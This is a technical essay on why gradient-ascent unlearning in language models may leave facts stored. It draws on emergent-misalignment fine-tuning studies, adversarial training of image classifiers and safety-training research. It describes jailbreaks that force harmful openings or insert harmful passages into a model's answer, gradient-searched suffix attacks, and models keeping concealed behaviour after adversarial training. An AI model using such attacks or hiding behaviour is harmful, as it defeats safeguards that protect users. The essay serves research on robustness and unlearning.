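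Activity measurements are not a simple substitute for weight distance. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activity on questions about a concept with its activity on the same questions after the concept's name was removed. If the model knows the concept, the differences tend to point in similar directions. The study covered about 45 unlearning runs with GA, NPO, DPO and two other methods. Where the directions were more scattered, examples in the prompt recovered less of the forgotten knowledge, with a rank correlation of −0.51. For other attacks, different measures were informative, and the relationship could reverse. None of the four attacks used retraining, so the result doesn't show whether scattered activity protects against relearning.

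Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of premise 5, which would compare the weight distances of a patch and an erasure that produce equal forgetting. The experiment would start two runs from the same model. One would train on a single wording of each fact and the other on ten, and both would stop when the logit gaps on the trained wordings had shrunk by the same amount. Tests on held-out wordings and neighbouring facts would show whether the second run had erased the facts without general damage.

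For plain gradient steps on ten wordings with equal gradient length, the earlier formula predicts that the wider change will be 2.3 times as long as the narrow one if the gradients' alignment is 0.1, 1.35 times if it is 0.5, and 1.05 times if it is 0.9. Differences that small would be easy to miss if the runs overshot the threshold by different amounts. With AdamW, the distance mostly reflects the number of steps, so the experiment would need plain gradient descent or a measure of size that matches the optimizer.

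## Cases where the cheapest change is not a patch

The smallest change that makes the trained wording unlikely can have any effect on other wordings. An erasure must also make those wordings unlikely, while a patch must keep them likely. By the subset reasoning behind premise 5, neither can be smaller than the smallest change, but that reasoning doesn't show which is closer to it in size. In some models, the smallest change that makes one wording unlikely may also make the others unlikely, so keeping them likely would take a larger change.

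### When the broad change is cheaper

The best-measured example comes from training that adds a behaviour instead of removing a fact. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field starts to give harmful answers in unrelated fields too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigated why training doesn't teach only the narrow task. The datasets paired ordinary questions, for example about medicine or extreme sports, with subtly harmful answers written by GPT-4o. Every model tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, became broadly misaligned.

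In one of their earlier experiments, 6,000 examples of bad medical advice led a model to give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The model still became broadly misaligned when good advice from other fields was added until only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Reducing the bad advice to a twelfth of the data prevented this, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

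Ordinary training didn't find the narrow solution. Finding it required penalising changes in the model's predictions on questions from other fields, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

The group then compared narrow and general solutions in a 48-layer model, changing only layer 24. They trained a narrow and a general version of a single vector added to the layer's activity, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. To measure efficiency, they scaled each trained change up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solution usually needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's, so the general solution was better even at the narrow task.

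To measure stability, they mixed each trained change x with noise y perpendicular to it:

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon\,y$$

As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three set-ups. A narrow model became broadly misaligned when training continued without the penalty.

The general solution was a smaller change than the narrow one only when measured by the weights. It moved the model's predictions about twice as far from the original's as the narrow solution did, even on medical questions, so the narrow solution would have been the smaller change if measured by behaviour.

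The two-weight example with its sensitivities swapped (3 for the shared weight, 1 for the private one) shows how this can happen. The smallest change, of length 2.9, lies mostly in the shared weight. If a penalty freezes that weight, the private one must move by 9.19, so the narrow change is 3.2 times as long. Once the penalty is removed, any remaining gradient points mainly along the shared weight, and further training brings back the broad change.

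Soligo and colleagues found evidence of such a shared direction. Adding a single vector to the model's activity produced misaligned answers, and removing it made misaligned models behave well again. Vectors from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8. They also found that general misalignment affects predictions of pretraining text more than a narrow change of the same size does. They suggest that pretraining creates an efficient representation of misalignment, which fine-tuning then uses, but they did no pretraining experiments. They acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise.

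If a single direction in weight space controlled a fact in all its wordings, gradient ascent on one sentence would mostly move the weights along that direction. The cheapest-perturbation argument would then imply that the probability of the other wordings falls too.

### Could misfires explain the difference?

A narrow model has to give harmful advice only if the question is medical. Its loss may be higher because this condition sometimes fails to trigger. The model then gives the bad answer a very low probability, which produces a high loss. Suppose a general model has a loss of 1.0 on every answer, while a narrow one has a loss of 0.9 on 95% of answers and 5 on the rest. The narrow model does better on almost every answer, but its average loss is higher, at 1.105.

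The weakness of this explanation is that language models recognise medical questions easily. A condition that triggered in every doubtful case would avoid most misses without making the model endorse atrocities when asked about history. A looser version may be more plausible, in which training reaches a good version of a simple rule sooner because the rule has fewer parts to get right. Comparing the two models' losses example by example would help test the misfire explanation. A few very large losses would support it, and slightly higher losses throughout would count against it.

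The answer matters for unlearning because gradient ascent (GA) corrects misses less strongly than ordinary training does. Ordinary training pushes hardest on answers that are still unlikely, whereas GA pushes only weakly on texts that are still likely, which are its misses. Suppose a GA run on ten texts should bring the average log probability down to −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01. If one text stays near probability 1, the run can still reach that average by lowering the other nine to −5.1. So if the narrow solution is worse in fine-tuning because of misfires, that disadvantage largely disappears under GA.

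### How robust the broad solution is

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to avoid the broad solution without adding a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They found no run with clearly better general behaviour at an equal or lower training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as they added test questions. This supports the view that the loss itself favours the broad solution, although they tested only a few schedules on one dataset.

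Other results suggest that the broad solution is less general than its name implies. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 real user prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, measured in the original model's activity, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.60).

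Rewriting training data in a different format without changing the content, for example by turning medical advice into short computer functions, lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. In a Qwen model, the misalignment direction learned from medical advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.46 with the direction learned from the same advice written as code. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical advice and from insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

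So a change can affect many topics and still depend on format, as forgetting did in Ye and colleagues' benchmark. A test of many paraphrases in one format would not detect that dependence.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned how easily models move between aligned and misaligned states. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and it didn't return in the last phase. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sharp turn in the adapter's path through weight space. This turn appeared in the first phase but not in the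 later ones.

This criticism doesn't directly undermine the finding that narrow models become broadly misaligned when training continues without the penalty, because those runs used the same medical data. It does apply to relearning tests after unlearning. If the retraining texts differ in length or style from the forgotten ones, the speed of recovery may be a poor measure of how far the weights are from the old solution.

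### Why a fact may behave differently

A model has to learn misalignment from thousands of varied examples, while a forget set may contain one sentence per fact. The number of examples alone can make the shared route the smaller change to the weights, as it did in the two-weight example with a hundred wordings. Soligo's group found that training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 one, could produce narrow misalignment without any penalty. These were poor solutions, because the resulting models gave bad medical advice much less often and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. Still, a forget set with one wording per fact resembles these small datasets more than it resembles the set of 6,000 examples.

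A model may also have no ready-made direction for a single fact. Careless or hostile speakers appear throughout pretraining text, so a direction for their behaviour helps to predict many passages, while Stephen King's birth year helps with far fewer. Directions for refusing, admitting ignorance or giving a wrong answer are more likely to exist. Moving the weights along one of these would lower the fact's probability across many wordings, but it would also make other facts less probable and could leave all of them stored. Rejection tuning on Llama 3 showed this pattern in Ye and colleagues' benchmark.

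Emergent misalignment therefore shows that a broad change can require a smaller perturbation than a narrow one, but not how often this happens for facts. It also shows that a broad change can alter how the model answers without removing any knowledge.

### When the narrow change removes everything there was

A patch leaves a fact in the model only if the model can express that fact in another wording. If the model has stored a text in only one wording, breaking that wording may be the correct way to erase it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) prove a version of this for a simple classifier in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*.

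The network sorts inputs x into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and its output is

$$N(\theta,x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j\,\max(w_j\cdot x,\,0)$$

Training changes only the first-layer weights w_j, which together form θ. The sign of the output gives the predicted class. Earlier theorems show that training such a network for long enough, once its loss is small, brings the direction of its weights close to one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These are the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, which here means classifying every example with a fixed margin using the smallest weights. At such a point,

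$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta N(\theta,x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

Each of the m training examples therefore contributes its own term to the weights. A GA step on example l subtracts a multiple of y_l∇N(θ, x_l). If the step size makes the coefficient equal to λ_l, the step removes that example's term and leaves the others unchanged.

In a linear model, where the gradients don't depend on the weights, that is nearly the whole proof. In the two-layer network, removing a term can switch some neurons on or off for the remaining examples, which changes their gradients. Melamed and colleagues therefore assume that the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the step hardly affects the other examples. They add a small correction to each neuron to restore the original pattern of activity, then show that the corrected network approximately satisfies the KKT conditions for the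 remaining data. The cosine between the network after the GA step and a rescaled version of this corrected network is at least 1 − 82ε/m, where m is the number of examples and ε measures how far the inputs may be from perpendicular. With ε = 0.01 and a thousand examples, the cosine is above 0.999.

The assumption is very strict, since it limits the inner product of any two inputs to ε/(4mn), where m is the number of inputs and n is the number of neurons. Melamed and colleagues illustrate their result with 10 random inputs of 1,000 dimensions and 400 neurons. With ε = 0.01, the limit would be about 0.0000006, but inner products between such inputs are typically about 0.03, so the experiment is far outside the range the proof covers. Even so, steps much smaller or larger than the predicted size gave a worse approximation, so the theory may hold in more cases than have been proven.

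Satisfying the KKT conditions is also necessary but not sufficient for matching the retrained model. A network retrained without the example would approach a point that satisfies them, but a nonlinear network can have several such points, and GA may end near a different one. In the linear model only one point satisfies them, so the GA step ends near the retrained model.

The proof also implies when to stop. After the correct step, the network's output on the removed example is close to zero, so both labels are about equally likely. If the correct label starts with a probability of 0.99 (log-odds of 4.595), a run that continues until the probability is 0.01 goes roughly twice as far as it should and leaves the example's contribution in the weights with its sign reversed. For a language model, the equivalent target is the probability a model would give the text if it had never seen it, and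 a much lower threshold goes past erasure. Jang and colleagues' test approximates this target with average scores on unseen text.

When several examples are unlearned at once, each can have its own step size under the theorem. Ordinary gradient ascent uses one learning rate for all of them, so it can overshoot on some examples before it has removed others.

The best candidates for this kind of erasure in a language model are arbitrary strings, such as a serial number that the model can produce only after one particular lead-in. A form-specific change leaves no other wording that works, so the difference in premise 5 is zero and the change is also fact-level erasure. But learning a fact from a single text doesn't guarantee that the model can produce it in only one wording. In Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri's experiments, models that had learned each fact from one description could often express it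 in new wordings. Testing the original model on other wordings before the run shows which case applies. If it already fails on all of them, failure on them afterwards is no evidence that unlearning spread.

The theorem itself doesn't extend to language models, which have many layers, are often trained on each text only a few times, and usually stop training before their weights approach a KKT point. Their training texts also share vocabulary and grammar, so the near-perpendicular condition is unlikely to hold for ordinary prose.

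In a further theorem, Melamed and colleagues draw the data from two clusters, one for each label. After one example is removed, the network still classifies new points from both clusters correctly with high probability, because the remaining examples in each cluster support its label. Similarly, if several training texts state a fact, removing one text's contribution should leave the fact available, as retraining without that text would. This is the right outcome for someone who wants to remove one document's influence, but a failure for someone who wants the model to lose the fact.

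### When ascent damages more than the listed texts

The proof depends on the removed example having little in common with the rest. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) study unlearning when the forget and retain sets are correlated. They judge unlearning by how closely a model matches one retrained without the forget set.

If all training examples have the same single feature and the same label, removing some of them should not change the trained classifier, because the others carry the same evidence. For example, a linear classifier with one weight w can be trained to minimise the average exponential loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)w². With λ = 0.01, the best weight is 3.39, both for the full data and for the retain set alone. If unlearning combines descent on the retain set's average loss with ascent on the forget set's, the two averages are equal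 and cancel. Only the penalty is left, so the best weight is 0. The classifier can then no longer predict the label, although unlearning should have left it unchanged.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, for a range of forget-set sizes, the retrained solution and the descent–ascent solution lie on opposite sides of the original weight. In those cases, even the first step moves the weight away from the retrained solution, so stopping early can't help.

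Further training on the retain set may not repair the damage either. In another of their examples, the training data consist of 14 points at four locations, and the best classifier gets 13 right. The engineer wants to forget two of the four points at one location. Ascent on those two cancels the loss from the two that should stay, so the location no longer affects the total loss. The best classifier for the new loss gets 10 of the 12 retained points right, while retraining would get 11. Because the worse solution is a local minimum, later descent on the retain set can remain stuck there.

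For a forget set chosen at random, a low score is itself a warning. A retrained model has never seen those examples, so it should do about as well on them as on any other new data. The probability that its accuracy on the forget set F differs from its test accuracy by at least ε is at most

$$2\exp(-2|F|\varepsilon^2)$$

With 500 examples, the probability of a 10-percentage-point difference arising by chance is below one in ten thousand. If test accuracy is 90% and a model scores 0% on the forget set, unlearning has pushed it far from the retrained model.

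Experiments with ResNet-9 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 tested GA at 35 combinations of learning rate and duration on nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. Some settings seemed to work for ten random images, but identifying them required comparison with retrained models, which an engineer normally doesn't have. The hardest forget sets contained images that strongly influenced the model's predictions for other images.

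These results cover only image classifiers and very simple models, and the proofs don't rule out a better-designed ascent method. But a forget text shares part of its gradient with ordinary prose, so the results may also explain why plain GA makes language models collapse.

A model can even lose general ability and keep the fact. Suppose the gap of the trained sentence depends on three weights. The first affects all prose and has a sensitivity of 2, the second stores the fact and has a sensitivity of 1, and the third affects only that sentence and has a sensitivity of 2. The smallest change that lowers the sentence's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 moves these weights by −2.04, −1.02 and −2.04. Suppose also that an unrelated sentence depends on the prose weight with a sensitivity of 2, that a multiple-choice question depends on the fact weight with a sensitivity of 1, and that the unrelated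 sentence and the correct letter both start at a probability of 0.99. The change lowers the unrelated sentence to 0.62, while the correct letter falls only to 0.97. If training continues until the weights have moved twice as far, the unrelated sentence falls to 0.03 and the correct letter to 0.93.

Ye and colleagues' Mistral model trained with NPO may be a real case, because its written answers partly collapsed but its multiple-choice answers barely changed. Broad damage is therefore not evidence that the model has lost the fact.

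Protecting the prose weight with a retain set would solve only half the problem. The smallest change would grow from 3.06 to 4.11 and the unrelated sentence would stay at 0.99, but the letter would still have a probability of 0.94.

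## Comparing the argument with narrow fixes in adversarial training

A forget set contains a finite number of examples, and a model can meet the training objective on all of them without losing the underlying facts. Researchers have documented a similar problem in image classifiers since 2016. Adversarial training is meant to make a network resist inputs altered to cause mistakes, but the network often learns to resist only the alterations used in training. Experiments on this problem show what kinds of narrow solutions training finds and which tests reveal them.

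### The worst case and its finite substitutes

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network misclassify it. Let x be an image, y its correct label, δ the change and S the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering the brightness of each pixel by at most ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim of adversarial training as

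$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an allowed attack can cause, and training adjusts the weights to keep it low. If it is close to zero for an image, no allowed change to that image can fool the network.

For a large network, the maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so engineers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

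$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient here is with respect to the pixels, not the weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it, and usually finds a more damaging change.

If training uses a fixed list of k changes instead, the worst case becomes an average over the list:

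$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(\theta,x+\delta_i,y)\Big]$$

Gradient ascent (GA) on a forget set has the same structure. A worst-case version of unlearning would lower the probability of the answer in whichever wording w makes it most likely, out of the set W of all wordings of the fact:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w\in W}\;\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x_w)$$

GA replaces W with the listed wordings, so a model can handle every listed wording without solving the worst-case problem. The first two premises of the cheapest-perturbation argument therefore apply to both adversarial training and unlearning: the loss contains only the listed cases, and many weight settings satisfy it.

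Training against FGSM can also protect against PGD when ε is small. Mądry's group notes that the loss around an image is then often nearly linear, so FGSM finds almost the same change as PGD. This resembles unlearning with high gradient alignment, where breaking one wording breaks the others. At larger ε, networks trained with FGSM had no resistance to PGD.

### Image classifiers that read the label from the attack

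Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions. When they used FGSM to make the attacked images for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of the original images correctly but 86% to 89% of the attacked ones. The higher accuracy on attacked images shows that the attack was no longer working.

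Kurakin and his co-authors call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to an image, so the change carries information about the label. They believe the network learned to recognise this simple, predictable pattern. When they trained and tested with a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label, accuracy on attacked images was 72% to 73%, below the 77.3% on original images.

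Their explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect for attacks computed without the true label. It suggests that after one-step training, a small step in the attack's direction can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Label leaking had also gone unnoticed in an older network that classified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. By comparing individual images, Kurakin and colleagues found leaked labels in 79 of the 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than that, so average accuracy still fell and the shortcut didn't show up in the average.

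A network trained on the one-step attack that avoids the true label was still vulnerable to attacks that take many steps. At the largest ε tested, it classified about 74% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under the many-step attack, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network under the many-step attack. Training at a single value of ε also gave resistance only at that value, so Kurakin and colleagues recommend drawing ε at random for each image.

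### Image classifiers that weaken the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same network and found a different easy solution. If a network is flexible enough, training against a one-step attack can bring the loss close to zero in at least two ways. The network can resist every allowed change, or its gradient can become a poor guide to which changes would cause a high loss. In the second case, which they call a degenerate minimum, the training loss is low because the attack produces only harmless changes.

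Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.3 fools the network and darkening it does not. If training makes the loss fall slightly before it rises as the pixel brightens, the gradient at the original brightness points towards darker values. A one-step attack then darkens the pixel and fails, although brightening it would still work. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The measurements fit this account. The average cosine between the directions found by one-step and many-step attacks was 0.13 in an ordinary Inception v3 network but 0.02 in the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was longer in the trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss hadn't simply become flat.

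Two kinds of attack exposed the problem. The adversarially trained network's error rate was 26.6% under a one-step attack computed from its own gradient, but 36.3% when Tramèr's group computed the attack on a different, ordinary network. The error rate rose to 64.8% when they took a small random step before computing the gradient, which moves the input out of any dip. An ordinary network had error rates of 69.6% without the random step and 80.0% with it, so the apparent benefit of adversarial training shrank from 43 percentage points to 15. The adversarially trained network even made more errors under the attack with the random step than under an attack with two gradient steps (58.3%).

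Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% in an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3. So the training had weakened the attack as well as making the network better at resisting it.

Tramèr and his co-authors say the degenerate minimum arises because the weights being trained also determine the attack. To remove it, they also trained on attacks computed on other networks, whose weights stay fixed. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. Attacks that used the trained network's own gradients with several steps or a random start still worked about as well as before, so the change removed one narrow solution without making the network robust in general.

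### Sudden collapse during training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) describe a failure they call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack run from ten random starting points. When FGSM started from the original image, the final network classified 85.18% of original images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. When FGSM started from a random point in the allowed range, accuracy on attacked images was 44.01%, not far below the 50.69% for training with PGD itself.

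They attribute the collapse to training attacks that were too limited. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by exactly +ε, −ε or zero, so the network never trains on changes in between. The same collapse occurred from a random start when they doubled the step size, which again pushed every pixel to the edge of the allowed range.

The details of the random start can greatly affect how well the training works. Tramèr and colleagues had also trained an MNIST network on attacks with a random first step. It scored above 90% under that attack but only 18% under a 20-step PGD attack. Wong's group points out that this method used a more restricted random start, which still left out intermediate changes. The two experiments used different datasets, so they don't isolate the effect of the starting point.

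*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) followed one CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under PGD fell suddenly at around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and test images. The FGSM test result was misleading even though the images were new, because the attack was the same one used in training.

The order of events in catastrophic overfitting makes these results awkward evidence for the cheapest-perturbation argument. Under that argument, a GA run should reach a form-specific patch first and affect other wordings later, if at all. In catastrophic overfitting, the network first becomes partly robust to PGD and then switches to the narrow solution. Wong and colleagues could recover some of the robustness by stopping early, which gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD but only 71.14% on original images. Training can therefore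 reach a narrow solution after a broader one, which doesn't suggest that the narrow solution was closest to the start.

Researchers have since proposed many remedies, but the cause is still disputed. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) recounts an explanation based on gradient masking, where the gradient stops being a useful guide for the attack. One remedy, GradAlign, trains the network to have similar input gradients at original and attacked images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that GradAlign and other methods don't adequately explain the mechanism. Plain FGSM training remains a standard example of the failure, and *SORA* (2026) uses it as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

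### Resistance to one kind of change

Using a stronger attack in training doesn't remove the problem if the set S is too narrow. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train an MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. PGD approximates the worst case over infinitely many changes, so this training covers much more than a finite list would, but it still leaves out any change that exceeds 0.3 at even one pixel.

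In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the network against two other kinds of change. The first limited the Euclidean length of the total change to 1.5. The second allowed changes of any size to at most 12 pixels. The table gives the network's accuracy against the most effective attack they tried on each image.

| Network | Up to 0.3 at every pixel | Total length up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels |
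|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with black-or-white input | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry's adversarially trained network | 88% | 35% | 0% |

The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. The network with black-or-white input scored 64% in the first test without adversarial training, just by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. The smallest successful change per pixel was typically 0.34 for both this network and Mądry's.

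Rounding is effective on MNIST because nearly all of the pixels start close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 to a black pixel leaves it below 0.5, so rounding erases the change. An attacker can move all 784 pixels by 0.3, for a total length of 8.4, and still achieve little. But a change with a total length of only 1.5 can move nine pixels by 0.5 each, which is enough that rounding can flip them. Whether a change is small therefore depends on how its size is measured, as it does for weight changes.

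The measured accuracy also depended on the attack. With the total-length limit, Mądry's network kept an accuracy of 88% to 96% against three standard gradient-based attacks, but an attack that used only the network's final decisions reduced it to 37%. Schott and colleagues note that the original evaluation had overestimated the total length needed to fool the network. Its median was above 5, compared with 1.4 when they used this attack.

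The lesson also applies to unlearning, where even a search for the paraphrase that best recovers a fact can miss that the model still picks the correct answer when the question is multiple choice.

### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Safety training for language models is a closer comparison, because it also starts from a trained model and changes how likely particular texts are. It often involves training the model on refusals to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that this mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. The model then refuses when it writes its own opening, but may comply if someone forces the answer to begin differently.

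*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety training mostly changes the first words of a refusal. A language model tends to continue a text in the way it began, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training assigns high probability to the rest, so the training has little to correct in the later tokens.

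They make this precise by assuming that, after some position, the model gives every next token in the training text a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is then shorter than

$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where C is a limit on how strongly the token scores respond to the weights. With ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.14C, and with ε = 0.0001 it is 0.014C. Most of the learning signal therefore comes from the early tokens.

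The evidence does not fully support this assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They found that the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but they describe the later values as around 0.5, not close to 1. The push on a token in training is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token at 0.5 still gets half the maximum push. The explanation could still hold on average, because the pushes from different refusals tend to cancel if the model's probabilities match how often each word comes next in the training refusals.

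GA also starts with the tokens the model is unsure of. In a memorised passage, these may often come near the beginning, before the model has enough context to recognise the passage. A run could then meet its threshold through one early token, even if the model would still continue the passage correctly from the next word. An engineer can check for this by supplying the first part of the forgotten passage and measuring the logit gaps in the rest.

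### Attacks that the safety training didn't include

Lyu's group also tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against another. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat in three ways. The first used ordinary refusals, and the second taught the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. In the third, the harmful passage could come at any point in a refusal, and the training chose the position where the model was most likely to continue it. The harmful passages used in training were 50 tokens long. The table shows how often an attack produced a harmful answer when the passage was 25 or 100 tokens long.

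| Training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Random position, 25 tokens | Random position, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Harmful passages at any position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that training on harmful openings transfers poorly to passages at random positions, but the figures also support a more favourable reading. With 25-token passages, the training lowered the success rate of the unlisted attack from 76.6% to 18.4%. In log-odds, which are less distorted by differences in starting rates, this drop is 62% as large as the drop for the trained attack. Much of the protection carried over, but a success rate of 18.4% is still too high if the aim is to stop such attacks.

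Training on passages at any position transferred better in the other direction, and the drop for harmful openings was 79% as large as the drop for random positions. This isn't a clean test of an unseen attack, because the random positions can include the start of an answer. Under either method, about 21% of attacks still succeeded when the harmful opening was twice as long as the passages used in training.

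The group then tried four attacks that change the user's prompt instead of the model's answer. After training on passages at any position, the success rate of an attack that uses gradients to search for a suffix fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The other three attacks succeeded at most 7.5% of the time before the training and at most 1% afterwards. This is evidence that protection can spread to quite different attacks, much as harmful training can spread to other topics in emergent misalignment. But the baseline was the model before any of this extra training, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the harmful passages and how much from further practice at refusing.

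Other research has found that a language model can retain a concealed behaviour after adversarial training, even when it no longer shows that behaviour on the inputs used in the training.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Adversarial training has a correct answer for every attacked image, so its loss can't fall below zero and the updates shrink once the network is confidently right. Gradient ascent (GA) has no correct answer to train toward, and its objective is unbounded, so broad damage after a long run may be unrelated to the kind of narrow solution seen in image classifiers.

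The starting weights also matter differently in image research and unlearning. Image researchers often train a robust network from scratch or add attacks early in its training, so the distance from the starting weights has no special meaning. Unlearning starts from a finished model that already stores the fact, and the argument depends on how far training must move the weights to remove it. Safety training is more like unlearning in this respect.

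The location of the narrow solution offers little support for premise 4, that the change is on the output side. Rounding the pixels acts at the input, and gradient masking changes how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Filtering early can be enough for adversarial images because they differ from ordinary ones only by a slight disturbance. A forget text is an ordinary sentence, and its other wordings share no disturbance that a filter could remove. The finding about safety training doesn't support premise 4 either, because it concerns the first tokens of an answer, and every layer of the network contributes to every token.

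These explanations concern which solutions satisfy the loss, and none depends on which solution needs the smallest weight change. Kurakin's group points to a predictable pattern in the attack, Tramèr's to the network's influence over the attacks used to train it, and Wong's to the limited range of input changes in training. Schott and colleagues describe the MNIST result as overfitting to one measure of distance.

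Lyu and colleagues come closer because they explain the result by the size of the gradients. A small gradient at late tokens means that training does little to change them. This is a claim about ease of optimisation, not about how far the weights would have to move to change those tokens. Their theorem for a whole training run does limit that movement, but it does so by assuming a cap on the learning rate, chosen so that the number of steps, the step size and the largest allowed gradient together can't move the weights far. Because the theorem assumes this small movement in order to show that late tokens stay nearly unchanged, it can't also be evidence that training tends towards small changes.

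Of the evidence about the broad solution, Mądry's experiments on network size are the most relevant to premise 5. Networks needed more capacity to resist PGD than to classify ordinary images, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. A broad requirement can thus be harder to satisfy than a narrow one, and a network that can't satisfy it may lose abilities it would otherwise have. But capacity is the range of functions a network can represent, so these experiments don't show how far a network that could satisfy both requirements would have to move.

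The comparison is even less direct because adversarial training usually recalculates each attack from the current weights. This prevents the network from succeeding by memorising a fixed set of altered images, but it also lets training succeed by weakening the attack, which is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues found. Plain GA has no counterpart to this minimum because the forget set stays the same as the weights change. A counterpart becomes possible once unlearning uses the model's own gradients to generate the perturbations it trains against.

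## Changing the training so that a narrow change no longer suffices

An engineer can address four of the five premises by changing the training. Adding wordings to the forget set changes what the loss contains. Requiring the forgetting to survive small disturbances rules out some of the weight settings that would otherwise satisfy the loss. Editing an early layer moves the change away from the output, and longer runs and other optimizers can take the weights further from their starting point. Premise 5 can't be addressed this way, because the subset reasoning behind it holds for any training method.

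### More wordings in the forget set

The two-weight example predicts that paraphrases help a lot when alignment is low. Training on six wordings instead of one raises the transfer to an unseen wording from 10% to 40% at a cosine of 0.1, but only from 90% to 98% at a cosine of 0.9.

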